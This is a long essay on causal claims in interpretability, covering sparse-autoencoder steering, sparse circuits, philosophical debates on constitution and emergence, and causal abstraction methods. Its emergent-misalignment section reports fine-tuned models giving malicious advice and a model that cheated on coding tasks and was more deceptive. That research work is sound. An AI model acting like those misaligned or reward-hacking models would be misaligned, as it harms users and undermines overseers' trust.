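Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features*, distinguished two properties that people tend to combine when they name a feature. An "input feature" responds to a pattern in the text. Increasing an "output feature" has an understandable effect on what the model writes. Few features scored highly on both properties.

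A feature that responds whenever a text mentions dogs may be useless for making the model write about dogs. When Arad and colleagues discarded features with low output scores, steering worked two to three times better and matched methods that learn from labelled examples. Researchers have found the same mismatch between selectivity and causal contribution in single neurons, so moving from neurons to features does not remove the need to test what each one does.

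### A direction behind broad misbehaviour

The best evidence linking a feature to a general tendency comes from emergent misalignment, in which narrow training makes a model misbehave widely. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Insecure code did not have this effect when users requested it for a computer security class.

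Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, extended this at OpenAI by training models on incorrect advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. They tested the models on 44 prompts and counted answers that showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts. When a user needed money quickly, one model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. Models trained on correct answers in the same fields did not become misaligned, so the wrong answers caused the misalignment, not the extra training itself. A version of GPT-4o without safety training also became broadly misaligned, so the erosion of safety training cannot be the only explanation.

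To find out what had changed inside the model, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features. They took the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most after the bad training and steered the original model with each one by adding the feature's direction to the model's activations. They then selected the ten features that most increased misalignment while leaving no more than 10% of answers incoherent.

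The strongest of the ten features, which the researchers called the "toxic persona" feature, responded to the speech of morally questionable characters. Increasing it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and decreasing it made the misaligned models behave better. Among the models tested, its change in activity also perfectly separated the aligned models from the misaligned ones. Many of the other nine features responded to sarcasm or fiction.

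The feature sometimes gave an early warning of misalignment. When the researchers mixed good and bad training examples, its activity rose substantially once 5% were bad, although the misalignment score was still zero. Misalignment appeared at 25% bad examples for health advice and 75% for code. The feature was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. That model scored zero on the main misalignment test but was more deceptive on other tests.

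These results support the claim that changing the feature changes a broad tendency, but they are weaker evidence that bad training produces misalignment through this feature. Steering a model away from toxic speech might suppress malicious answers regardless of their cause. A more direct test would hold the feature at its original value in a misaligned model, change nothing else, and measure how much of the misalignment disappears. The ten features were also selected for steering well, so their success at steering is not surprising. But the researchers selected them by increasing them in the original model, and steering with the same features also reduced misalignment in several models with different training.

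The tendency doesn't seem to consist of a single feature, either. Increasing the toxic persona feature produced more recommendations of illegal acts but not more factual errors, while increasing one of the sarcasm features did produce factual errors. None of the ten features reproduced the full mix of misbehaviour seen in any of the misaligned models.

Some support comes from *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025), in which Soligo, Turner and colleagues found a direction without an autoencoder, by taking the average difference in activity between misaligned and aligned answers. Removing this direction reduced misalignment even in models trained on different data. In August 2026, *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* extended the two-way steering test to Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using the same 10%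 limit on incoherent answers. Unlike GPT-4o, these models have public weights, so other researchers can repeat the test.

Wang and colleagues say their case was fairly easy because they already knew what misbehaviour to look for, a grader could detect it, and the models had changed only through a short period of training. They also tried one part of the search using only the training examples instead of the misalignment prompts. The toxic persona feature and three of the sarcasm features were still among the 100 features that had increased most, but they do not know how they would test such features' effects without knowing which misbehaviour to measure.

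### Objections to learned features

One objection is that learned features leave out part of what the model uses. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao et al., 2024) describes an autoencoder with 16 million features trained on GPT-4. When its reconstruction replaced the model's activations, the model's predictions became about as poor as those of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. Attribution graphs show this reconstruction error as a separate source of influence, so readers can see when most of the arrows come from errors and the graph fails to explain the behaviour. Even an incomplete set of features can contain one that reliably changes behaviour.

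The objection that the features depend on the autoencoder is harder to answer. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), Leask, Bussmann and colleagues found that larger autoencoders discover features that smaller ones miss, and that some features can be split into others. A feature for Einstein, for example, could split into features for scientists, Germany and famous people. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Paulo and Belrose changed only the random starting weights. Two autoencoders with 131,000 features each shared only about 30% of them.

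These findings make it difficult to say that a model contains a definite list of features. They matter less for a claim about a single direction, because researchers can test that direction's effects even if another autoencoder would divide it differently. Soligo and colleagues' results suggest that the misalignment direction, at least, is not just a product of one autoencoder.

Features have also done poorly on practical tasks. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, used them to classify text in 113 data sets and found no consistent advantage over simpler methods, even when there was little data or the labels contained errors. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, found that asking a model to write about a concept steered it better than any method that changed its activations. They also found that the difference between two averages detected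 concepts better than an autoencoder did.

Arad and colleagues' results answer part of this, because the earlier tests often steered with features that respond well to a concept but steer poorly. Defenders of autoencoders can also argue that these tests favour simpler methods by specifying the concept in advance, when the point of an autoencoder is to suggest concepts nobody had thought of. Wang and colleagues report that their autoencoder helped them make progress faster than simpler methods did. This is a reasonable defence of autoencoders as a source of hypotheses, but it isn't evidence that their features are the parts the model computes with.

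Steering can also push a feature far outside its normal range. Suppose a feature's activity never exceeds 5 in ordinary use, and a later neuron responds only when that activity exceeds 10. Raising the feature to 20 activates the neuron and may change the answer, although the feature never normally has this effect. In the Anthropic experiments, researchers often set a feature to a negative multiple of its normal activity, a value it can't reach by itself. Wang and colleagues' limit on incoherent answers excludes steering that makes the model too incoherent, but a model can write fluently in a state it would never normally enter.

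Vinograd and colleagues addressed this problem well by comparing the activity they induced with the activity the same neurons showed while the mice watched a fight. The equivalent test for the toxic persona feature would be to raise it in the original GPT-4o only to the level it naturally reaches in the misaligned models. If that were enough to cause misalignment, it would be much better evidence that the feature also causes it in those models.

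### When single neurons are enough

Researchers may also have given up on neurons too soon. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced circuits of ordinary neurons and found them about as sparse as circuits of autoencoder features. Around a hundred neurons were enough to control whether a model made verbs agree with their subjects. When a model was given a city and had to name its state's capital, small groups of neurons represented the intermediate step, the state, and changing them changed the answer. Groups of neurons can therefore do some of what researchers thought required learned features, without the reconstruction error that autoencoders introduce.

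Another approach is to train a network whose neurons are easier to understand. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues forced nearly all of a language model's weights to be zero during training, so that each neuron had only a few connections. They then looked for the smallest part of the model, or circuit, that could still do a given task when everything else was set to its average activity. These circuits were about a sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

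One task was to close a quotation in computer code with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In the sparse model, one neuron detected that a quotation mark was present and another distinguished single marks from double ones. An attention head later copied this information to the end of the text. The circuit still worked when the researchers removed the rest of the model, but failed when they removed the circuit's few connections.

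For this task, someone can describe what each neuron does and then check that the description accounts for the behaviour. But the sparse models were small and needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability. They may also solve tasks differently from ordinary models, as image classifiers trained with a penalty on selectivity may have found different solutions from those trained without one. The researchers have begun to connect sparse models to existing ordinary ones, so that changing a neuron in the sparse model produces a corresponding change in the ordinary model, but the results are preliminary.

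## Is it the neurons or the whole that does the causing?

Philosophers usually require a cause to be distinct from its effect. This raises a problem when researchers say, as they often do, that certain neurons cause a mouse's choice or that a feature causes a language model's bad behaviour, because the neurons are parts of the mouse and the feature is a pattern inside the model. Craver, Glennan and Povich (2021), in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, quote the philosopher David Lewis's example that speaking a whole sentence doesn't cause someone to speak the first half of it. In their own neural example, a spike begins with a rise in the neuron's voltage. The rise causes the voltage to peak and fall, but it can't cause the whole spike, because it is part of the spike and would be causing itself.

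Claims about accuracy have the same difficulty. The claim that the bed unit in Zhou and colleagues' image classifier raises accuracy combines two claims, that the unit causes certain answers and that those answers partly make up the accuracy. Craver and colleagues favour splitting other claims about parts and wholes in the same way.

### Making up a behaviour and causing it

Philosophers use the term "constitution" for the relation between a whole's behaviour and the activities that make it up. *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness* (Baumgartner and Gebharter, 2016) illustrates it with the Mimosa, a plant that moves its leaves when touched. Potassium ions leave certain cells, which causes the pressure in those cells to drop, and their tissue collapses. The leaf movement consists of these changes, so it happens at the same time as them rather than afterwards as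 a further event.

In *Explaining the Brain* (2007), Carl Craver proposed a test, called mutual manipulability, for whether a part of an organism is relevant to a behaviour. The part is relevant if experimenters can change the behaviour by changing the part, and change the part by changing the behaviour. For example, a worm backs away when someone taps its head. If silencing a touch-sensing neuron stops this response, and making the worm back away makes the neuron fire, the neuron is part of the mechanism.

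Testing in both directions seems to exclude things that merely accompany a behaviour. For example, blood flow in the brain changes during many mental tasks, and some brain scans rely on these changes. Craver argued that the increase in blood flow is not part of the mechanism, because preventing it would not prevent someone from doing the task.

### Intervening on a whole

The second half of the test, changing the part by changing the whole, is the problem. Craver relied on the philosopher James Woodward's definition of an ideal intervention. When an experimenter intervenes on X to test whether it affects Y, the intervention must not affect Y by any route that bypasses X.

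Let T be the number of the imaginary animal's four relay units that are active. An experimenter can raise T from 2 to 3 only by switching on a relay. The intervention reaches the relay directly, not by way of T. Baumgartner and Gebharter argue that this is true of every whole:

1. A whole's behaviour can't change unless at least one of its parts changes. (Philosophers say that the whole supervenes on its parts.)
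2. So anything that changes the whole's behaviour also changes a part.
3. Parts and wholes do not cause each other, so the change in the part does not come about through the change in the whole.
4. An ideal intervention on the whole may affect the part only through the whole.
5. So no ideal intervention on a whole can change its parts.

Touching a Mimosa, for instance, causes both the leaf movement and the changes in the cells. Statisticians call such an intervention fat-handed, because it affects the outcome by more than one path. Romero (2015), in *Why There Isn't Inter-Level Causation in Mechanisms*, describes the problem as an inconsistent triad. Woodward's theory of causation, Craver's test and the claim that parts and wholes don't cause each other cannot all be true as usually understood.

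The same is true of artificial networks. Training GPT-4o on bad advice changed its weights, which gave it a broad tendency to misbehave. A model can't gain such a tendency without a change in any of its weights or activations.

One response, which few philosophers accept, is that constitution is an unusual kind of causation that runs in both directions at once. Woodward later relaxed his definition to let an intervention on a whole also affect the parts it supervenes on. Baumgartner and Gebharter reply that, under the relaxed definition, a part and a whole that pass Craver's test would count as causing each other. They add the condition that it must be possible to change a cause strictly before its effect changes. The Mimosa's cells and leaves fail this condition because they change together.

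That makes the theory consistent, but the evidence is still ambiguous. If every intervention on the leaves also affects the cells directly, the two would change together even if neither made up the other. Baumgartner and Gebharter suggest using repeated failures to move the leaves without changing the cells as evidence. Suppose every new way researchers find to move the leaves also changes something in the same cells. A series of common causes would fit these results, but wouldn't explain why nobody ever finds a cause of the movement that doesn't affect the cells. If the changes in the cells make up the movement, no such cause can exist. The conclusion is always provisional, since the next experiment might find one. This search is unnecessary for a network's accuracy, because the definition of accuracy already refers to the network's outputs.

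### Testing what lies between input and output

A post on the Brains blog, *A Note on Constitutive Relevance in Mechanisms*, objects that scientists carry out mutual manipulations all the time, so an argument that they are impossible must contain a mistake. Craver and colleagues explain what the scientists are doing by treating a behaviour as a process that runs from an input, such as a tap on a worm's head, to an output, such as backward movement. On their account, scientists who appear to intervene on the whole worm are really intervening on the input.

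- Silence the neuron, tap the worm, and check whether it still backs away.
- Drive the neuron without a tap, and check whether the worm backs away.
- Tap the worm, and check whether the neuron fires while the worm backs away.

Each experiment tests an ordinary causal claim about events at different times. If the neuron passes all three, it lies causally between the input and the output. Harinen (2014) had proposed a similar idea in *Mutual Manipulability and Causal Inbetweenness*.

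Craver and colleagues also require that the activity an experimenter produces in the neuron be of the same kind, and in an overlapping range, as the activity the tap produces. For example, brushing a worm's head makes the touch neuron fire faster, and extreme stimulation can kill the neuron, but it doesn't follow that brushing kills it. Vinograd and colleagues made this kind of comparison between induced and normal activity in their mice, but many experiments that steer language models with features do not.

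The reply avoids impossible interventions, but Baumgartner and Casini (2025), in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, argue that it no longer describes constitution, because a neuron between a tap and a movement is an intermediate cause. Şerban (2026), in *Rethinking interlevel experiments*, likewise concludes that the new account reduces constitution to causal mediation, which Jones and Kording think is what most systems neuroscientists are really asking about. Experimenters may not mind the reduction, because they know how to test for mediation.

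They should also heed Baumgartner and Casini's distinction between changing a system's input and changing how the system responds to inputs. Tapping a worm changes its input, but changing how it responds to taps would require something like rewiring its brain. Similarly, a new prompt changes a language model's input, whereas ablation or training changes how the model responds to its inputs. Accuracy and lasting tendencies are facts about how a system responds to many inputs, so tracing one signal from input to output explains only one of those responses.

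The three experiments can also mislead if they are run under different conditions. Baumgartner and Casini describe a system in which a part responds to the input under one background condition and affects the output only under others. Each experiment can then succeed under a different condition, even though no signal travels from the input through that part to the output. They propose keeping the background fixed, blocking the other routes, and checking whether changing the input still changes the output. This is difficult in an animal, but in an artificial network an experimenter can use the same prompts throughout and hold the other routes at their recorded values.

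A part that fails the experiments may still belong to the mechanism. Craver and colleagues point out that either of a person's two kidneys can regulate the concentration of the blood, so removing one has no effect on it. The experiments therefore can't show that a part is irrelevant. Baumgartner and Casini consider this a serious loss, because Craver's original aim was to separate the relevant parts from the rest.

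Some necessary parts are not between the input and the output. Craver and colleagues want to include the bracket that holds a bicycle's pedals in place, although pedalling doesn't affect the bracket. The imaginary animal's tonic unit is similar, because the animal can't turn without it but the light doesn't affect it. Baumgartner and Casini object that a part can't be "between" two events if the first doesn't influence it. It seems clearer to call the tonic unit a background condition and to say that the relays carry the signal.

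### The exclusion argument

Even if a whole can't cause the activity of its own parts, it might still cause other things. A decision might cause an arm to move, for example. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim challenges this too, with his exclusion argument in *Mind in a Physical World* (1998). Applied to an animal's decision to turn left, the argument runs roughly as follows.

1. The decision supervenes on the animal's neurons, so it can't differ unless their activity differs.
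2. The decision is not identical to the pattern of neural activity, because a different pattern could have produced the same decision.
3. The neural pattern is sufficient to cause the muscles to contract.
4. If an event has a sufficient cause, nothing else at that time also causes it, except in cases of overdetermination, such as two bullets hitting a victim at once.
5. Movements are not overdetermined in this way.
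6. Therefore the neural pattern causes the contraction and the decision does not.

Kim used the argument to challenge the second premise, not to show that minds have no effects. He thought mental states that have effects must be reducible to physical ones.

The same argument would seem to take causal power away from neurons too, since they are made of molecules, and molecules of smaller particles. Causal power would "drain away" to the lowest level of physics, a phrase that Hoel (2025) borrows from earlier philosophers in *Causal Emergence 2.0*. A neuroscientist who uses the argument to deny that decisions cause anything would then have to deny that neurons do either.

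Kim replied that a whole can have causal powers that none of its parts has. A ten-kilogram table, for example, can do things that no single particle in it can. By the same reasoning, a neuron can have causal powers that its parts lack, and a pattern across a hundred neurons can have effects that no one of them has. The exclusion argument therefore gives no reason to explain behaviour one neuron at a time. It applies only when two descriptions of the same neurons are offered as rival causal explanations of the same effect.

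### Choosing the cause that fits the effect

Another answer is that one of the two descriptions usually fits the effect better. The philosopher Stephen Yablo (1992) imagined a pigeon trained to peck at anything red. It pecks at a scarlet triangle. The triangle's being scarlet was sufficient, but the pigeon would also have pecked at a crimson one. Its being red is the better cause to name, because the pigeon pecks when the triangle is red and not otherwise. Yablo called such a cause proportional to its effect. In Woodward's version, which suits experiments, the best variable to choose is the one whose changes match changes in the effect.

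The imaginary animal has four relay units, and its chance of turning is 0.1 plus 0.2 for each active relay. If only relays 1 and 3 are active, the chance is 0.5. There are at least three ways to describe the cause.

| Description of the relays | Does every change in it change the chance of a turn? | Does it register every change in the chance? |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly which ones are active (16 patterns) | No. Swapping relay 1 for relay 2 leaves the chance at 0.5 | Yes |
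| How many are active (5 values) | Yes | Yes |
| Whether at least two are active (2 values) | Yes | No. Going from two to four raises the chance from 0.5 to 0.9 |

Proportionality therefore favours the number of active relays. The exact pattern contains irrelevant detail, and the yes-or-no description leaves out something that matters. So the principle doesn't always favour the highest level or the lowest. It also predicts that swapping one relay for another will have no effect, which experimenters can test.

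Dalgleish and colleagues' experiment on mice comes close to a real example. The number of stimulated neurons explained much of how often the mice licked, and stimulating new neurons gave about the same result as stimulating familiar ones. It may therefore be better to name the number of active neurons as the cause, rather than any particular set, at least among the neurons the researchers chose and for this simple behaviour.

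The best description depends on which effect we want to explain. Hoel notes that a signal arriving at a neuron can be sufficient to make it fire but not to produce one exact exchange of ions, because the movement of ions is partly random. Citing the signal can therefore explain the spike, but explaining the exact exchange of ions would take much more detail. The best description also depends on the wiring. If two of the relays added 0.3 each and the others 0.1 each, "two relays active" could mean a chance of 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7, and an instruction to activate two relays would be ambiguous.

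Someone who accepts Kim's argument can agree with all of this and still say that the exact pattern was the real cause, and that proportionality only identifies the most useful explanation. The disagreement is partly over what causation is. Two sufficient causes seem to compete if causing means producing. But if it means making a difference, as Woodward holds, the pattern and the number can both be causes, because we use them to answer questions about different changes. This second meaning is closer to what silencing and stimulation experiments measure.

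### Why predicting every neuron may not be enough

In *Causal Reductionism and Causal Structures*, Grasso, Albantakis and colleagues (2021) argue that finding a cause for each neuron's activity still leaves something to explain. They agree that someone who can predict each neuron can predict the whole brain, but they think a complete list of causes must also include the causes of what several neurons do together.

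Simulated frogs illustrate this. The frogs eat small bugs on their left or right but must jump over a large, dangerous bug, which looks like a left bug and a right bug joined together.

- One species has three central neurons: one for left bugs, one for right bugs and one for large bugs.
- A second species has only the left and right neurons. A large bug activates both, and the frog jumps over it.
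- A third species consists of half-frogs with one central neuron each. If a left half-frog and a right half-frog happen to sit side by side in front of a large bug, each reacts to its own half of the bug and leaps sideways, and both escape.

Explaining one neuron at a time gives the same account of the two-neuron frog and the pair of half-frogs: the left half of the bug activates one neuron and the right half activates the other. On this account, the whole bug is a cause only in the three-neuron frog. But the two-neuron frog has also evolved a way to detect large bugs, while the half-frogs have just been lucky.

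To distinguish these cases, Grasso and colleagues mathematically cut the pair apart, so that the two neurons work independently, and calculate how much less probable the pair's cause or effect becomes. They define α as this drop in probability for the cut that makes the least difference. α is zero in the half-frogs but above zero in the two-neuron frog, so the pair there counts as a mechanism with its own cause, the large bug.

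A smaller example shows what the pair can add. Neurons P and Q feed neurons R and S. R fires when P and Q are in the same state, and S copies Q. If R and S both fire, R's firing means that P and Q were both on or both off, and S's firing means only that Q was on. Together, they mean that P and Q were both on. If R instead fired only when P and Q were both on, its firing alone would establish this, and considering R and S together would add nothing.

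A reductionist can reply that the joint cause follows from the separate facts. If Q was on and P matched it, then P was on. Grasso and colleagues would accept the deduction but deny that it makes the joint cause redundant, because they count anything that makes an irreducible difference as a cause. They take this principle from integrated information theory, a disputed theory of consciousness. People who don't accept the principle may prefer to say that the separate causes interact. Both sides can agree that the experiment is to measure the interaction between the two neurons.

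### Measuring causal power at two levels

Proportionality is a criterion for deciding which description fits a given effect. In 2013, Erik Hoel, Larissa Albantakis and Giulio Tononi went further and claimed that a higher-level description can have more causal power than the lower-level one it summarises. They called this causal emergence.

Their measure was effective information, the information in bits that a system's next state carries about its present state when all present states are equally likely. One bit is enough to answer a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. The formula is

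EI = H(next) − average H(next | present)

where H = −Σ p log₂ p measures uncertainty, and p is the probability of each possible state. The first term is the total uncertainty about the next state. The second is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the present state.

Suppose a system has four states. From state 1, 2 or 3, it moves at random to one of those three, and from state 4, it stays where it is. If each state is equally likely at the start, each is also equally likely next, so the uncertainty about the next state is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Knowing that the system started in one particular state among the first three leaves log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits of uncertainty, and knowing that it started in state 4 leaves none, for an average of 1.19 bits.

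Now group states 1 to 3 as A and call state 4 B. A always leads to A, and B to B.

| Description | Total uncertainty | Remaining uncertainty | Effective information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four states | 2 bits | 1.19 bits | 0.81 bits |
| Two groups | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |

The simpler description scores higher because it removes the random movement among states 1 to 3 but keeps the distinction that has reliable consequences. According to Hoel, the 2013 version of the theory reversed the exclusion argument by excluding the lower level, because the higher level had more causal power.

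### Where the extra information comes from

The comparison uses different starting probabilities at the two levels. Making A and B equally likely is the same as giving states 1, 2 and 3 a probability of 1/6 each and state 4 a probability of 1/2. With those probabilities, the four-state description has a total uncertainty of 1.79 bits and a remaining uncertainty of 0.79 bits, so its information is 1 bit, the same as for the two groups.

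The opposite choice, making the four states equally likely, also produces a tie. A then has a probability of 3/4 and B of 1/4, and both descriptions have 0.81 bits. In general, grouping states can discard information but can't add any, as long as both levels use the same probabilities. The gain of 0.19 bits comes entirely from changing the probabilities between the two calculations. Hoel acknowledges that several people have criticised the measure's equal weighting, citing Eberhardt and Lee (2022) and Scott Aaronson (2017).

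He still recommends equal weights at each level. Otherwise, he argues, to measure how strongly a light switch affects a bulb, we would have to weight the two by the number of atoms in each. This is a fair point about the four-state system, since A gets three quarters of the weight only because someone chose to divide it into three states. But if neither set of weights is privileged, the difference between 0.81 and 1 comes from comparing two sets of experiments, one that sets the system to each of the four states equally often and one that chooses equally between the two groups. It doesn't show that the groups have an effect that the states lack.

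Under Hoel's revised theory, there can be a gain even when the weights are the same at both levels. One version of his new measure amounts to dividing the information by log₂ n, the most that n states could carry. The results for the four-state system, with matching weights at both levels, are as follows.

| Weights on states 1, 2, 3 and 4 | Information, four states / two groups | New measure, four states / two groups |
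|---|---|---|
| 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 0.81 / 0.81 | 0.41 / 0.81 |
| 1/6, 1/6, 1/6, 1/2 | 1 / 1 | 0.50 / 1 |

The new measure doubles in both rows because log₂ n falls from 2 to 1, not because the groups carry more information.

The other version adds how sufficient causes are for their effects, on average, to how necessary they are, and subtracts 1, without dividing by anything. With the second set of weights, it rises from 0.60 for the four-state description to 1 for the two-group description. The four-state description treats whether state 1 leads to state 2 or state 3 as uncertain, while the two-group description ignores the difference. So the gain is real in the sense that causes at the higher level determine their effects more reliably, but those effects are less specific.

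Hoel gives an example where the old and new theories give different results. A system has eight states in two groups of four, and it never leaves the group it starts in. The original measure shows no gain from grouping the states, which Hoel regards as a failure to detect emergence, while the new measure shows a large gain. A critic would expect the original result, because the groups are the same size, so weighting the states equally also weights the groups equally.

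The revised theory also no longer selects a single level. It works up from the lowest level to the highest and credits each with the amount it adds to the score. In one eight-state example, the lowest level scores 0.66 and grouping adds 0.33. Hoel concludes that higher levels contribute to a system's causal workings without excluding the lower ones. He accepts that the higher-level description is fully reducible to the lower one, but holds that the gain is not. Calling the gain an extra causal contribution seems too strong to me, because anyone who knows how the four states behave can work out exactly how the two groups will behave.

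### Applying the measures to neural networks

Researchers have applied these measures to several kinds of network. The review *Emergence* (2025) describes a study of protein networks in more than 1,800 species, which generally found more causal emergence in multicellular organisms than in single-celled ones. Hoel cites earlier work in which effective information changed as artificial neural networks learned, and suggests that his revised theory could help with AI interpretability. But his own examples are small abstract systems, most with eight states.

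An artificial network's internal calculations usually involve no randomness, but grouping can still raise the score if several states lead to the same next state. Suppose states 1, 2 and 3 all lead to state 1, and state 4 leads to itself. With equal weights at each level, the effective information is again 0.81 bits for the four states and 1 bit for the two groups. Artificial networks often merge states like this, for example when a neuron outputs zero for every negative input. The objection about weights applies here too.

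A more practical obstacle is the number of possible groupings. Four states can be grouped in 15 ways and eight in 4,140, while just 20 neurons that are either on or off have more than a million states. Hoel describes shortcuts that estimate the gain without trying every grouping, but they require a complete table of the probabilities of moving from each state to every other, which nobody has for a brain or a large language model. *Emergence* also notes that the original theory requires researchers to choose a method of grouping beforehand.

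Many groupings would misdescribe the system. If state 1 led to state 4 while states 2 and 3 stayed within A, the effect of setting the system to A would depend on which of the three states the experimenter used. For each grouping, Hoel therefore starts the system in every possible state, compares the grouped and original descriptions over the next five steps, and discards the grouping if their predictions differ at all.

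## When is a higher-level description a correct causal account of a network?

A higher-level description leaves out details, and it is causally correct only if those details make no difference to the effects it describes. If they do make a difference, experiments can give conflicting results, as happened with cholesterol. Researchers once thought that total blood cholesterol affected the risk of heart disease, so they gave patients diets that raised or lowered it. Some experiments found that higher total cholesterol increased heart disease, while others found the opposite.

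Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, explain the conflict with an example from Peter Spirtes and Richard Scheines (2004). Total cholesterol is the sum of two types, LDL and HDL. According to the medical consensus they cite, LDL is harmful and HDL is protective. A diet that raises LDL and a diet that raises HDL can therefore increase the total by the same amount but have opposite effects on the heart. This makes "raise total cholesterol" an ambiguous intervention, because its effect depends on which type is raised.

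Interventions on groups of neurons can be ambiguous in the same way. Let m be the mean activity of two units, a and b. An experimenter can set m to 1 in many ways, including these three.

| a and b | Mean | Output if it is a − b | Output if it is a + b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 and 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 0 and 2 | 1 | −2 | 2 |

The mean of a and b is a usable cause of the output if the output is a + b, because setting the mean to 1 always gives 2. It is not a usable cause if the output is a − b, since pairs of values with the same mean can have different differences.

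Rubenstein and colleagues proved a more general rule for linear systems in which one group of units drives another. The first group's mean is a usable cause of the second group's mean if every unit in the first group has the same total effect on the second. Suppose units a and b drive units c and d. Unit a sends 0.7 of its activity to c and 0.3 to d, while b sends 0.2 to c and 0.8 to d. If a and b are 2 and 0, then c and d are 1.4 and 0.6. If a and b are 0 and 2, then c and d are 0.4 and 1.6. The mean of each group is 1 in both cases, although c and d change. Researchers who describe a brain region by its average activity make a similar assumption about its connections.

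The rule also assumes that the experimenter sets the whole group at once. Driving neuron a alone doesn't set the mean, because neuron b can still vary. An experiment on one neuron therefore differs in kind from one on the population's average, and it may not show what changing the average would do.

### The consistency condition

A structural causal model makes this idea precise. It lists a system's variables and gives an equation for each one, except those from outside the system, such as the input and random noise. An artificial network is already in this form, because its weights supply an equation for every neuron. Lorenz and Tull (2026) point out in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* that this differs greatly from studying brains or the weather, where nobody has the true low-level model.

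Let M be the low-level model, E the high-level one, and τ a map that translates states of M into states of E. If μ is an intervention on M, then τ(μ) is the matching intervention on E. The two models are consistent if

τ(M(do(μ))) = E(do(τ(μ)))

Suppose someone intervenes on a network's neurons, lets the network run, and translates the result into high-level terms. If the higher-level description is a correct causal account, they must get the same result by translating the intervention into high-level terms first and then running the high-level model. This must hold for every intervention under consideration.

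When the output of the two units is a + b, the high-level model has the single equation "output = 2m", where m is the mean of a and b. Setting a to 2 and b to 0 gives an output of 2, and so does the translated intervention, setting m to 1. If the output is a − b, no high-level equation can work, because m = 1 would have to give 2 when a and b are 2 and 0, but −2 when they are 0 and 2.

Méloux and colleagues describe a version of this criterion for neuroscience that Grosse-Wentrup and colleagues proposed in 2024. If two brain states have the same high-level label, each possible behaviour must have the same probability whichever state is imposed. A stricter version also requires the states that follow them at the next moment to share a label.

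### Why the allowed interventions matter

Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, showed that Rubenstein and colleagues' original definition was too easy to satisfy. If nobody ever intervenes on two systems and each stays in a single state, mapping each system's state to the other's satisfies the definition. A model of a thermostat and a model of a mouse's brain would then each count as a correct account of the other.

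Another of their examples, restated for neurons, compares two systems. In the first, neuron 1 drives neuron 2. In the second, the neurons are not connected, but the experimenter's light always switches both on or both off. Switching neuron 1 in the first system gives the same result as switching both neurons in the second, so each model again passes as an account of the other. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) describes a similar case, in which a high-level model still passes without one of its causal connections.

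Beckers and Halpern therefore added three requirements. The map between states must determine which interventions correspond, so that they can't be paired for convenience. Every high-level state must correspond to at least one low-level state. The models must also agree under all outside conditions, not just under a well-chosen probability distribution over them. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019) adopted this stricter definition because the original was arguably too flexible.

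Constructive abstraction, the version of abstraction that Beckers and Halpern expect to be most useful, sorts the low-level variables into separate groups. Each group determines one high-level variable, except for a leftover group that holds everything the explanation ignores. The groups can't overlap, because high-level variables that share parts may be impossible to set independently. Suppose two variables count the black pixels in the top half and the left half of a 100-by-100 grid. Both halves include the top-left quarter, so if all 5,000 pixels in the top half are black, the left half must contain at least 2,500 black pixels. Features in superposition share neurons, so sorting a network's neurons into separate groups may not separate its features.

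Lorenz and Tull treat the consistency condition as the rule that all the main definitions share, but they see no consensus on which definition suits which situation. They also propose a stronger definition, in which each step of the high-level model, and not just its response to interventions, must match a specific set of low-level parts.

### Testing an algorithm inside a network

Suppose a network has learned to add three numbers, x, y and z. A researcher can test an idea about how it does this as follows.

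1. Propose an algorithm. Here, the network first adds x and y to get a subtotal, P, and then adds z.
2. Choose an alignment map, which says which parts of the network stand for which variable. Here, a few units in a middle layer stand for P.
3. Run an interchange intervention. Give the network the numbers 1, 2 and 3, but overwrite those units with their activity from a run on 4, 5 and 9.
4. Make the same swap in the algorithm. P is now 4 + 5 = 9, and adding the original z gives 12. If the network also answers 12, the two match.
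5. Repeat this for many pairs of inputs. The proportion of matches is the interchange intervention accuracy.

If the network adds y and z first, and the chosen units hold that subtotal, the swap gives 1 + 14 = 15, and the proposed explanation fails the test. But if the second input had been 4, 5 and 6, both algorithms would have given 12. A false explanation can therefore pass a single swap test by coincidence, so the researcher needs input pairs for which rival algorithms give different results.

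A low score is harder to interpret than a high one, because the algorithm may be wrong, or the network may use it but store P somewhere other than the neurons tested. If the network spreads P across neurons that also carry other variables, no choice of whole neurons will give a good score.

### Learning the alignment map

Distributed alignment search deals with this problem by learning the map. Like research on features, it looks for directions in a layer's activity, but it evaluates a direction by the effect of swapping the activity along it.

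The method rotates a layer's activities, h, with a matrix R, which turns the axes without stretching them. The first few rotated coordinates, Rh, represent the high-level variable. For each pair of inputs, the method runs the network on the first input, replaces those coordinates with their values from the second, rotates everything back, and runs the rest of the network. It then adjusts R, but not the network's weights, to bring the network's output closer to the one the algorithm predicts. The researcher then measures the accuracy on pairs not used to fit R.

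For example, suppose two neurons encode two variables, P and Q, with activations a = P + Q and b = P − Q. On the first input, P is 1 and Q is 2, so a is 3 and b is −1. On the second, P is 5 and Q is 1, so a is 6 and b is 4. The researcher wants to change P to 5 on the first input and leave Q at 2.

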